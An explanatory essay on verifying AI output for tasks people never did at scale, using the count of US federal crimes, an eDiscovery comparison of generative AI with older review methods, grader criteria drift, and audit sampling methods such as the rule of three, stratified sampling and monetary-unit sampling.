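# Checking AI work on tasks that humans never performed at scale

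## What kind of work is this, and why do the usual checks not apply?

Newly feasible work is work that people could always have done but that was too expensive to do in bulk before AI. Examples include reading every deed in a county and comparing the laws of fifty states on a single point. AI can now produce the results, but it is hard to know how many are wrong, because people never did these tasks at scale and so there is no record of how well they do them.

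The US Department of Justice learned how much labor such work takes after it set out in 1982 to count the crimes in federal law, hoping to persuade Congress to revise the criminal code. After two years its lawyers had only a rough guess of about 3,000, according to Surani, Gailmard and colleagues in *What Is the Law?*. Ronald Gainer, who ran the count, joked years later that several lifetimes would not be enough to find the answer.

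According to Baker (2008), in *Revisiting the Explosive Growth of Federal Crimes*, the lawyers went through every page of the US Code by hand because they had found that computer searches consistently undercounted. Baker, a law professor who twice updated the count, dates it to early 1983. Later counters had less time and read less of the Code. In 1998, an American Bar Association task force decided that a section-by-section review was too massive for its purposes and instead searched for variants of the words "fine" and "imprison". Baker started from the same search terms and found that they missed some crimes, since Congress can create an offence by adding a subsection to an old statute without using either word. He estimated that there were at least 4,450 crimes by the end of 2007. Two think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center, arrived at more than 5,199 in 2019. The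 House Judiciary Committee's *Count the Crimes to Cut Act* (2025), a report on a bill to have the crimes properly counted, lists these attempts and concludes that neither Congress nor the Justice Department knows how many federal criminal laws there are.

That bill passed the House in December 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee reported it in April 2026. It would make the department list every statutory crime, its penalty, the state of mind required for a conviction, and the number of prosecutions in each of the past 15 years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2159, Count the Crimes to Cut Act* (2026) puts the department's cost at $7 million, assuming it would need 35 attorneys at $185,000 each. A government could afford that, but those attorneys would then be unavailable for other work. Surani and colleagues have since used a language model on the same code for their STARA legal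 surveys, and San Francisco has reviewed its mandated reports with similar help.

It is hard to say how much of today's AI use is of this kind. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Their examples included interactive data dashboards, tedious documentation and testing, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, so if the two averages can be multiplied, about a sixth of all their work would not have been done without Claude.

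The 27% is a self-reported estimate from staff at one AI company, who answered under their own names about their employer's product. It is also coarse, because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered five bands, each 20 percentage points wide, so estimates of 1% and 19% fell in the same band. The question was whether anyone would have done the work without Claude, so the figure includes small repairs and handy tools as well as bulk reading. The share of work that was actually infeasible before is probably lower.

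METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap because it hypothesized that people drift towards tasks that now take less effort but were not worth much to begin with. It also distrusts the answers, because people in an earlier METR study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. If METR is right about the drift, a fair amount of newly feasible work does not deserve a laborious check, though a list of crimes that Congress means to use in writing legislation does.

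### What ordinary work brings with it

If a law firm knows that its junior lawyers miss one relevant document in five, an AI system that misses one in ten is an improvement, and the firm can defend using it. The junior lawyers' record is the reference performance, or human baseline, and its main use is to set the acceptance threshold. Without it, nobody can judge a miss rate of one in ten until they work out how much harm a miss does. For an AI listing federal crimes, the natural baseline would be the Justice Department's count. But according to *Measuring the Explosive Growth of Federal Crime Legislation* (Baker, 2004), the department published neither the count nor its criteria, and the totals appeared only in more general articles about code reform. So nobody can compare an AI's list with the department's to see which provisions each missed.

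Familiar work also has a history of errors. An experienced auditor knows which entries people usually get wrong and spends the most time on those. The federal code has only a short record of errors, and it concerns keyword searches, which miss provisions that don't contain the keyword. A language model that reads each provision in full may avoid that error but make others. Surani and colleagues point out that many subsections are sentence fragments that can't be understood without the parent provision, and that others depend on terms defined in distant sections. It is sensible to look for mistakes in these provisions, but this is still a prediction about where the model will fail, and a checker who looked only there would miss errors elsewhere.

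Reviewers in an established field have learned the same rules and have had their own mistakes corrected, so a second reviewer will mostly agree with the first. Counting crimes is not an established field, so Gainer's team had to make up a rule. They counted a statute covering several acts that match traditional crimes, such as theft and fraud, as several crimes, but counted a statute covering several acts with no traditional counterpart as one. Baker learned this from Gainer personally, and warns that people using different criteria will get different counts.

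Even where a profession exists, the person who receives the AI's output may not belong to it. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages to OpenAI's ChatGPT from users in eight groups of occupations. Most of the messages were generic, such as requests for help with an email. Of those specific to an occupation, 43.5% concerned tasks traditionally done by an occupation other than the user's. Chin and Richmond suggest that, if the pattern lasts, workers may need training to evaluate AI-assisted work outside their expertise. Professionals might also lose the skills they need to review work in their own field. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" among its staff, in which supervising Claude requires the same coding skills that relying on it may erode.

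Last, ordinary work has users who complain about errors. A wrong number in a telephone directory gets corrected because someone dials it. Newly feasible work often has no regular users yet, and the most worrying errors are omissions, which give users nothing to complain about. A crime missing from a list might be discovered only when prosecutors charged someone with it. Fields and Emshwiller (2011) describe a retired logger in Idaho who went looking for arrowheads on federal land with his son, apparently unaware that a 1979 law made this a felony. He received a year's probation and a $1,500 penalty. Some documents also have hardly any readers. Surani and colleagues quote a former member of Congress who admitted to generally not looking at many of the reports that Congress had required.

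### The basic terms, on one table of counts

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 provisions of a legal code and flags those that create a crime. The numbers below are invented.

| | Creates a crime | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| AI set it aside | 180 | 9,220 | 9,400 |
| Total | 720 | 9,280 | 10,000 |

The column headings depend on ground truth, which is missing in practice. Ground truth means the correct answers, as far as anyone can establish them. These are usually the decisions of an adjudicator, the person who makes the final decision on an item.

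Prevalence is the share of all items that have the property sought, here 720 of 10,000, or 7.2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that the AI was right to flag, here 540 of 600, or 90%. Recall is the share of the items the AI should have flagged that it did flag, here 540 of 720, or 75%. Surani and colleagues care more about recall for legal surveys. Someone who reads the 600 flagged provisions will find the 60 false ones, but the 180 missed crimes are scattered among 9,400 provisions that nobody plans to read.

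Overall accuracy can badly mislead when prevalence is low. This AI gave the right answer on 9,760 of 10,000 provisions, or 97.6%, but missed a quarter of the crimes. The elusion rate, the share of relevant items among those set aside, also looks harmless at 1.9%. A lawyer who read 100 of the discarded provisions would find about two crimes on average, and might well conclude that the AI had worked well.

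Filling in the whole table would mean doing the work that the AI was supposed to save, so people estimate it from a random sample, in which chance picks the items and each item has a known probability of selection. An audit sample is a random sample of outputs that people then check. Say a lawyer checks such a sample of 100 of the 600 flagged provisions and finds 90 of them correct. The best estimate of precision is 90%, but another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Here the 95% interval runs from roughly 82% to 95%, and the method used to calculate it produces intervals that contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of items. If the lawyer misreads statutes, the estimate will be wrong by an amount that the interval does not reflect.

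Lawyers are expensive, so an alternative is to use an AI judge, an AI model that marks another model's outputs as right or wrong. An AI judge can mark all 10,000 provisions, but its marks are not ground truth because it also makes errors, and someone has to estimate its error rate.

### Three cases

How well any of this works depends on what it takes to judge one item. The House bill requires a list of crimes, and that list contains all three of the cases that matter.

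A lawyer can usually tell whether a provision carries a criminal penalty by reading it in context, but people have never judged every provision in the US Code because it runs to about 33 million words. This kind of work is relatively easy to check. By reviewing a few hundred provisions drawn at random from a list of such provisions, a lawyer can get a usable estimate of the entire list's precision in a few days, though estimating recall takes more effort. People seem to steer towards work that is easy to check when they can. One engineer at Anthropic, for example, praised Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

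The bill also calls for a count of how many times the department prosecuted each offence in each of 15 years. Checking a single entry could mean going back through years of case records. People can judge these items, but only with a lot of work. The same is true of a good deal of automated science, where the surest way to check an analysis may be to redo it. The same statistics apply as before, but the samples are small. If a reviewer has time to check only 20 items and finds 18 of them correct, the estimate is again 90%, but the 95% interval widens to about 68% to 99%. An organisation could hardly base a decision on a range that wide, so the temptation to use an AI judge is strongest in these cases.

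The original question was how many federal crimes there are. Baker notes that federal law has no general definition of a crime, and this also complicates questions that look more factual. His example is the statute on unlicensed money-transmitting businesses. Amendments in 2001 added a subsection with a knowledge requirement and removed a state-of-mind requirement from an existing provision. Whether Congress weakened the protection for defendants depends on whether one treats the statute as a single crime or as several. Nobody can reliably judge such an item, in the sense that two careful lawyers may disagree with no further fact to settle it.

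Work can also end up in this last case because it has a right answer that no available expert can verify. Where a definition is missing, someone can write one, as Gainer's team did. The items then become easy to judge, but the resulting count is only as good as the rule. Where the expertise is missing, no rule will help. Checkers can still measure whether several attempts at the question agree, but the attempts can all agree and be wrong. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot readily evaluate, has the most to offer where judging an item takes great effort or is beyond anyone's ability. It has much less to offer where a lawyer can settle the matter in five minutes.

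## What counts as an error when no accepted standard exists?

An error rate can't be measured until someone decides what a correct answer is, and competent people decide differently, even in work with a long history. Lawyers have reviewed documents in bulk for decades because each side in a US lawsuit must hand over the documents that are responsive, meaning those that fall within the other side's request. They have also measured their own consistency more often than most professions. In 2026, two groups of specialists examined the same review and had the same expert's answers, but still disagreed about whether AI had done better than people.

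### The Redgrave study

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to review 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry records. Both used software from the company Relativity. The first was aiR, a generative AI tool that labels each document according to a written prompt. The second was an older machine-learning process in which first-pass reviewers label documents and the software uses their decisions to choose which ones to show them next.

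The test of responsiveness was hard. Keeling, a managing partner of the firm, writes in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's website, that a document had to contain evidence about compliance with federal requirements, or about violation or reckless disregard of them. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. The older process took a team of 24 about 1,123 hours, while aiR took about 18 hours of attorney time. Cimplifi, the vendor that supplied the team, says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

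To grade both processes, one subject-matter expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's output and found 73 responsive. Measured against his decisions, aiR had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, and the older process had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision. Recall figures based on 73 documents are rough, but the 95% intervals (78% to 94% for aiR, 52% to 75% for the older process) do not overlap.

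Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed Redgrave's data in October and argued that the two processes had been doing different tasks. In the older process, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a first-pass reviewer also accepted it. Nobody filtered aiR's selections in this way. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, so the older process could hardly have exceeded 66% recall, however good its software was. Cormack and Grossman therefore calculated recall for both tools on both tasks:

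| | Software decides alone | First-pass reviewers have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older process | 97.2% | 64% |

Redgrave's headline compares the 88% in the first column with the 64% in the second. Within each column, aiR has no advantage.

The second column is persuasive, but the first is less so. Reviewers had seen 34,409 of the 45,004 documents in the older process, so its 97.2% recall appears to require handing over about three quarters of the collection. The published percentages imply that aiR flagged less than a quarter. Cormack and Grossman concede that using the older process this way would probably be disproportionate. Their better candidate is S-CAL, which learns from reviewers' decisions on 2,000 documents and then classifies the rest alone. They find it about as effective as aiR, though they developed it themselves and so have a stake in the result.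 They did build it from open-source code, whereas Redgrave's prompts remain confidential.

Redgrave still has a good case. A client chooses between whole processes, and the reviewers are part of the older one. If they throw out a third of the documents the expert wants, the client loses those documents, and aiR avoided that loss with less than 2% of the labor. Cameron, a legal technology analyst who is otherwise critical of the study, says in *Gen AI TAR* that it also resolved close calls against the AI. So 88% against 64% seems a fair comparison of two workflows as one firm ran them on one set of documents, but it isn't good evidence that generative AI reads documents better than the older software does. Whoever wrote aiR's prompt may simply have had a view of responsiveness closer to the expert's than the reviewers did.

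The two sides have argued about human filtering before. In a 2020 article, Keeling and three co-authors found that attorney review significantly improved the quality of a production, the set of documents handed over. Grossman and Cormack objected that such screening raises precision but lowers recall. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues rejected the criticism in *Humans Against the Machines*. Redgrave's new figures look much like what Grossman and Cormack predicted.

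### How much professionals agree

Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement by overlap, also called the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both people accept divided by the number at least one accepts. In Redgrave's sample, the expert accepted 73 documents, and the published figures imply that the first-pass reviewers accepted about 124, with 48 in common. At least one side accepted about 73 + 124 − 48 = 149 documents, so the overlap is about 48/149, or 0.32. The two sides agreed on about 90% of the sample, mostly because both rejected the many irrelevant documents, which the overlap measure doesn't count.

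An overlap of 0.32 is normal for this work. In the earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, overlap between pairs of professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. If two people accept equally many items and their overlap is J, the recall of one measured against the other is 2J/(1 + J), so these overlaps correspond to recall of 27% to 52%. Recall in that range would look very poor if one of the two reviewers were an AI.

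People don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. When one state archivist judged the same records at different times, the overlap was between 0.602 and 0.806, which corresponds to recall of 75% to 89%. An AI with 80% recall and 80% precision against his first set of answers would have matched them about as well as he did himself. Beyond that level of agreement, a checker can't use his answers to tell the AI's errors from his own inconsistency.

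After his blind review, Redgrave's expert reconsidered 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had flagged, this time with aiR's reasons in front of him. He changed ten to responsive and called six more borderline. Cameron calculates that the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. This is a minimum, because nobody asked him to reconsider documents he had accepted. Keeling points out that he stood by most of his decisions, so he was not just deferring to the tool. But no second expert reviewed the changes, and Cameron notes that nobody can tell whether aiR's reasoning corrected him or merely persuaded him. Counting the ten as responsive would raise aiR's precision from 28.6% to about 33%, and adding the six borderline documents would raise it to about 36%.

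The review team checked its own work by sampling the documents it had set aside, and reported that it had found 100% of the responsive ones. The expert's sample put the figure at 64%. Cameron's explanation is that the team's check could not detect documents that a reviewer had wrongly rejected. More generally, a team that checks its work by its own standard won't discover that its standard differs from its client's.

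### Why the criteria move

A person's standard can change while they apply it. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to extract well-known names from tweets. Two of them at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Several people also added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

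Some of this drift is just learning. The move from "all" to "most" is more worrying, since it brought the standard closer to what the model already did. A checker who gets used to an AI's most common fault may stop counting it as a fault, and the measured error rate will then fall even though the output hasn't improved.

The 2024 study was small and used a model that is now very old, but the difficulty lay mainly with the graders. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, saw much the same difficulty among 12 people with experience of AI evaluators, who scored essays, products, job candidates or patients for triage. The participants worked out their criteria gradually from the outputs, and one wondered whether the list of criteria would ever be complete. Shankar worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation.

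Raters' ordinary inconsistency can look like a drift in their standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance, and the relative weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. Individual ratings were so noisy that only a change of more than about 4.4 points could be confidently counted as a real change of mind. Despite the paper's title, this looks to me more like noise than a shift in standards. The distinction matters because averaging over several raters reduces noise but doesn't help if they have all drifted in the same direction.

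### Fixing the standard before measuring

One well-known remedy is a codebook, a written set of rules and examples for classifying items. For the list of federal crimes in the previous section, the codebook should include a rule like Gainer's for statutes that cover several acts. It should also cover edge cases, such as a section that only sets the penalty for breaking another section, or an expired provision that is still printed in the code. The people who need the list should settle these questions, because the right answer often depends on how the list will be used.

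A codebook should also list what shouldn't count in an answer's favor. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They kept disagreeing even after the researchers simplified the task, so simplifying the task doesn't remove the need for explicit rules.

Next, two lawyers apply the codebook to the same batch of provisions, including some that the AI set aside, without seeing each other's answers or the AI's. They calculate their overlap and then go through every disagreement, correcting slips and filling any gaps in the rules before trying a fresh batch. Shankar and colleagues suggest having people reassess earlier outputs after the criteria change. Otherwise, the final error rate mixes two standards. The rules should be settled before the lawyers check the audit sample, and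 if a rule changes later, they must recheck the items it affects.

An adjudicator decides the disagreements that remain. The adjudicator should see both lawyers' reasons but not know which of them agrees with the AI, given what happened with Redgrave's expert. Written reasons for each decision can go into the codebook as new examples. Where the law is unclear, though, another adjudicator might have ruled differently.

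The lawyers should also grade errors by severity, because omitting a felony is much worse than citing the wrong subsection. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) does this in MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which AI agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. Its 129 criteria have four levels of importance, with base weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1. Even with these weights, an agent that returned the starting file unchanged would generally score around 50%, because many criteria concern structure and format. Reporting the rate of serious errors separately is safer than relying on a weighted average.

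Finally, the error rate needs a strict and a lenient version. In an invented example, two lawyers check 200 provisions that the AI listed as crimes. Both accept 170, both reject 12, and they disagree about 18. If any objection counts as an error, the rate is 30 in 200, or 15%. If only agreed errors count, it is 6%. If an adjudicator rejects 7 of the 18 disputed provisions, it is 9.5%. Checking more provisions would narrow the sampling interval around each rate, but it wouldn't close the gap between 6% and 15%, which comes from how an error is defined.

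The choice of which grades count as responsive can reverse a comparison. aiR sorts documents into grades, and it reached 88% recall only when Cormack and Grossman counted its "marginal" and "error" categories as responsive. On this liberal reading, its overlap with the expert was 0.275, lower than the first-pass reviewers' 0.322. When they counted only "responsive" and "highly responsive" documents, its overlap was 0.421, higher than both the reviewers' figure and the 0.361 for S-CAL, the method Cormack and Grossman prefer.

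### What the work requires, or what people usually achieve

Once the rules are fixed, someone still has to decide how many errors are acceptable. The limit can be based on how well people usually do or on what the work needs. MBABench-2.0 uses the second approach. To pass a task, an agent must get every final answer right and may break at most one other criterion in the most important group, then two, three and two in the groups below. The benchmark allows these errors partly because its AI judge wrongly faults 1.82% of satisfied criteria. At that rate, a perfect workbook would pass about 95% of the time.

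The best agent passed 16% of the tasks. One agent answered all 130 questions in a task correctly but still failed it, because its workbook used fixed dates and broke when key inputs changed substantially. Those flaws would matter to a firm that planned to reuse the workbook, but might not matter to one that needed the numbers only once.

Poeltl and colleagues chose not to report a human pass rate. They argue that it would depend on the modelers' experience, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work first, none of which has a standard setting. A reliable figure would also require several qualified people to do each task, and a task can take up to 33 hours. These are good reasons not to treat one human number as a fixed reference point. But without any human pass rate, a bank can't tell whether a 16% pass rate is worse than what its own analysts would manage.

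There is evidence that people could meet the standard. Experts wrote a correct solution to every task, and each criterion that the AI judge grades has a solution, modified where necessary, that satisfies it. This does not show that one workbook can satisfy all the criteria at once, though the top agents did pass some tasks under the more tolerant rule.

For newly feasible work, the standard usually has to come from what the work requires. One advantage is that such a standard doesn't carry over the faults of existing practice. For example, the legal profession widely accepts first-pass review as a reasonable basis for handing over documents, but Redgrave's team found 64% of what the expert wanted. By custom, an AI that only matched the team would be acceptable, regardless of what was in the 36% it missed.

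The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the requirement. MBABench-2.0 uses weights that finance experts set by judgment, but those experts could start from published modeling codes that the industry largely agrees on. Anyone listing federal crimes has much less to go on, and should probably start by considering who will use the list. An AI with 90% recall might be good enough for a legislator looking for obsolete offences to repeal, who can tolerate some omissions, but dangerous for someone checking whether an act is a crime.

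## What can a random sample of the output show?

Suppose an AI has read a county's archive of a million property deeds and recorded the date and sale price from each one. A clerk draws 400 deeds at random, compares the AI's entries with the originals, and finds mistakes in the entries for 6 deeds. The best estimate of the error rate is 1.5%, or about 15,000 deeds with mistakes in their entries across the archive. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55% to 3.2%, or roughly 5,500 to 32,000 deeds.

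The example is invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any archive of that size. At five minutes a deed, the clerk can check the sample in about 33 hours, while one person would need about 40 years to check the whole archive. The clerk doesn't need a record of how well people read deeds or a list of typical mistakes, so the method suits tasks that people have never done at scale.

### Why chance has to pick the items

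If 1.5% of the deeds are wrong, each random draw has a 1.5% chance of hitting a wrong one. This is true whatever the wrong deeds have in common, even if nobody knows what that is. It stops being true once a person chooses the deeds. A clerk who checked 400 faded, handwritten deeds might find 60 mistakes, while one who checked the 400 most recent deeds, all neatly typed, might find none. Neither 15% nor 0% would be a reliable estimate of the error rate in the whole archive.

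The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Under its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), auditors may pick out items that look likely to be wrong, but it is incorrect to project the results to the items they didn't pick. Picking items haphazardly, with no pattern in mind, doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor still can't calculate how precise the result is.

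Looking for suspicious items is still a quick way to find and fix mistakes, and GAO lets auditors combine it with random sampling. For example, they can check every inventory item worth more than $10 million and sample the rest. The clerk could likewise check and correct all the handwritten deeds, then use a random sample to estimate the error rate in the typed ones.

A random sample can still mislead if the list it is drawn from is incomplete, so GAO has auditors test the list for completeness and look for duplicates. If someone forgot to scan a box of deeds, no sample of the AI's output will include them. Finding omissions requires a different sample, drawn from a source that contains the missing items.

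Some items may also be impossible to check. If 8 of the 400 originals turn out to be illegible, replacing them with legible ones could make the estimated error rate too low, because the AI probably had trouble with the same 8. GAO has auditors treat an item as an error when they can't test it in any suitable way. That would raise the clerk's count from 6 to 14 and the estimate to 3.5%. It may count some correct items as errors, but it can't miss any errors among the 8.

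Each of the 6 wrong deeds in the sample represents 2,500 in the archive, so dismissing one as a fluke removes 2,500 errors from the estimate. GAO's auditors can leave an error out only if they have highly persuasive evidence that it is unrepresentative, confirm by testing that the same type of error doesn't exist elsewhere, and get the audit director's approval.

It helps to fix the sample before anyone sees a result. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how language models handle misleading context, included a human check of 150 test items. A program chose the items using a fixed random seed before the checking began, without using any model's responses. Nobody could swap an awkward item for an easier one without leaving a trace.

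### How many items to check

The 95% interval, from 0.55% to 3.2%, contains the error rates that are reasonably compatible with finding 6 mistakes in a sample of 400. If the true rate were 0.55%, a sample of that size would contain about 2 mistakes on average, and only one sample in 40 would contain 6 or more. If the true rate were 3.2%, the average would be about 13, and only one sample in 40 would contain 6 or fewer.

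More checking narrows the interval, but slowly. The table assumes that 1.5% of the sample is wrong each time.

| Deeds checked | Wrong | Clerk's time | 95% interval | Wrong deeds in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 17 hours | 0.3% to 4.3% | 3,100 to 43,000 |
| 400 | 6 | 33 hours | 0.55% to 3.2% | 5,500 to 32,000 |
| 1,600 | 24 | 133 hours | 1.0% to 2.2% | 9,600 to 22,000 |
| 6,400 | 96 | 533 hours | 1.2% to 1.8% | 12,000 to 18,000 |

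Four times as much work roughly halves the width of the interval, but the extra work is worth doing only if it could change the decision. If the county would use the data at any error rate below 5%, checking 400 deeds is enough, and the other 500 hours of work wouldn't affect what it decides.

The size of the archive has little effect on the width of the interval. A common approximation for the interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of items checked. The archive's size, N, affects the width only through a further factor of √(1 − n/N). With 400 checks, this factor is 0.9998 for a million deeds and 0.98 for ten thousand, so the interval for the smaller archive is only about 2% narrower. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for audits of US public companies, likewise states in *AS 2315*, its standard on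 audit sampling, that the number of items in the population has "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small".

An AI can therefore read ten million deeds instead of one million without adding to the clerk's work. But the number of mistakes grows with the archive, and the same interval would then mean 55,000 to 320,000 wrong deeds.

The approximation is poor when errors are rare. For 6 mistakes in 400, it gives an interval of 0.3% to 2.7%, which puts the upper end about 5,000 deeds too low. Statistics software can calculate the exact interval.

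### When the sample contains no errors

Finding no mistakes in a sample doesn't mean that there are none in the rest of the output. If the error rate is p, the chance that n random items are all correct is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound on the error rate. This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of the rule because some were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications from endoscopic operations. They recommended it for samples of more than 30.

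If the clerk had found all 400 deeds correct, the upper bound would be 3/400, or 0.75%, and the archive could still contain 7,500 wrong deeds. (The rule puts the whole 5% on one side. The intervals in the table leave 2.5% at each end, which would raise the bound to 0.92%.) In an example from PCAOB, an auditor who can tolerate an error rate of 5% and finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. This fits the same rule, since 3/60 is 5%.

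A small sample gives a very loose bound on the number of faulty items. The *MisleadQA* check covered 15 items from each of two groups of 200, and all of them passed. As many as 34 of the 200 items in each group could still be faulty. Four groups looked equally clean in the results because their samples had no faults, but two of those samples had 35 items, which gives a much tighter bound.

The bound is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the actual rate. Drug regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make such effects look more common than they are. The clerk should report 0 mistakes in 400 and give 0.75% as the upper bound, not as the error rate.

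Proving that errors are very rare takes a lot of work. To show that the archive contains fewer than 100 wrong deeds, the clerk would have to spend 2,500 hours checking 30,000 deeds and find no mistakes.

### Sampling by group

An average can hide groups where the AI does badly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined an AI system that reads clinical notes for facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use. Across 81 notes and 28 categories, the system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, but agreement in single categories ranged from 58% to 100%. Chance alone would put the lowest of 28 categories somewhat below the average, but with 81 notes in each category, it can't explain a gap of 30 points.

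A plain random sample often contains too few items from a small group to reveal this. If 2% of the deeds are in Spanish, a sample of 400 will include about 8 of them. Stratified sampling avoids the problem by dividing the items into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The overall accuracy is then the sum of each group's share of the archive times its sampled accuracy:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

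Here w is a group's share, a is its sampled accuracy, and k is the number of groups. Suppose the AI labeled its work "confident" on 900,000 deeds and "unsure" on 100,000. The clerk checks 200 from each group and finds 1 mistake in the confident group and 21 in the unsure group. The sampled accuracies are 99.5% and 89.5%, so the overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 89.5% = 98.5%. Dividing the 22 mistakes by the 400 deeds checked, without the weights, would give an error rate of 5.5% instead of 1.5%.

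This works even if the AI's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right, a common problem in language models called miscalibration. The formula uses confidence only to sort the deeds into groups. If the AI reports 99% confidence in a group but is right 80% of the time, the random sample from that group will show about 80% accuracy. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the groups will all be about equally accurate and sorting the deeds will gain nothing, but the estimate will still be sound.

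How to divide the checks between the groups is a harder question. With k groups, the variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of w²a(1 − a)/n over the groups, where n is now the number of checks in each group. The square root of the variance gives the typical error, meaning the typical distance between the estimate and the truth over many repeated samples. If the accuracies in the example are the true ones, 400 checks work out as follows:

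| Division of 400 checks | Confident | Unsure | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups, plain random sample | about 360 | about 40 | 0.61 |
| By group size | 360 | 40 | 0.59 |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 0.50 |
| By size and variability | 270 | 130 | 0.47 |

The last row follows Neyman allocation, the classical rule for minimizing variance. It makes each group's sample size proportional to the group's size times the spread of results within the group. A group where nearly everything is right has little spread, so it needs few checks.

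Equal division does well here, but it can also go badly wrong. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits on a benchmark with known answers, so they could compare each estimate with the truth. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and asked for the probability that each of its answers was right. It answered 80.54% correctly. They sorted the answers into bands by stated confidence, then drew 5,000 samples for each audit budget and each way of dividing the labels.

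With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every confidence band got the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when each band got labels in proportion to its size. By the standard formula, a plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Dividing the labels equally among the bands was therefore much worse than ignoring confidence, and about as accurate as drawing 75 labels at random. Dividing them in proportion to band size reduced the error about as much as adding 50 labels to the plain random sample would.

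This is because most of the answers fell in a few large bands. Equal division put many labels in the sparse bands and left too few for the large ones, which largely determine the result. In the invented example, the confident deeds could be checked less because nearly all of them were correct. But GPT-5.5 got one answer in five wrong, and most of those errors must have been in the large bands, since the sparse bands held few answers.

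Neyman allocation cut the typical error only a little further, to 2.41 points, even though Choi and colleagues calculated it from the true answers. A real auditor wouldn't have those answers and would have to estimate the spread, for example from a pilot of 10 items per group. A pilot that small can easily contain no mistakes, and under a naive rule the auditor would then stop checking that group. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues add half a correct and half an incorrect answer to each pilot.

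Relying on predictions instead of a pilot carries a similar risk. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), a rule that predicted each group's spread from an AI judge's scores gave too few human labels to a group that still contributed a lot of uncertainty. *TS-Neyman* (2026) revises the division as labels come in, which should help correct a bad early guess. For most audits, dividing the checks in proportion to group size is a safe start. Extra checks for a small, doubtful group make sense when the rest of the archive is nearly all correct, or when someone wants to know about that group in particular.

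The method also kept its average error near zero at every budget, which supports the claim that miscalibrated confidence does no harm. Choi and colleagues found that all eight models they tested on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images, were overconfident, one of them by 59.6 points. But the experiments used multiple-choice questions with known answers, where the label is always right, whereas a clerk reading old deeds would sometimes get the label wrong.

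### Weighting by consequence

So far every deed has counted equally. If the county wants to estimate the total value of property sold, a mistake in the price of an office tower matters more than one in the price of a garage. Financial auditors handle this with monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar, rather than every item, the same chance of selection. An auditor can line up all the recorded dollars, pick every 300,000th after a random start, and check the items that contain those dollars. An item worth $300,000 or more is certain to be selected, while a $3,000 item has a 1% chance.

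GAO works through an example with that interval. An auditor finds a $50,000 error in a $500,000 item and a $100 error in a $1,000 item. The $500,000 item was certain to be in the sample, so it represents only itself, and its error counts as $50,000. The $1,000 item was one of many small items that the auditor might have drawn, and it represents $300,000 worth of them. Its error was 10% of its value, so it counts as $30,000. The estimated total error is $80,000.

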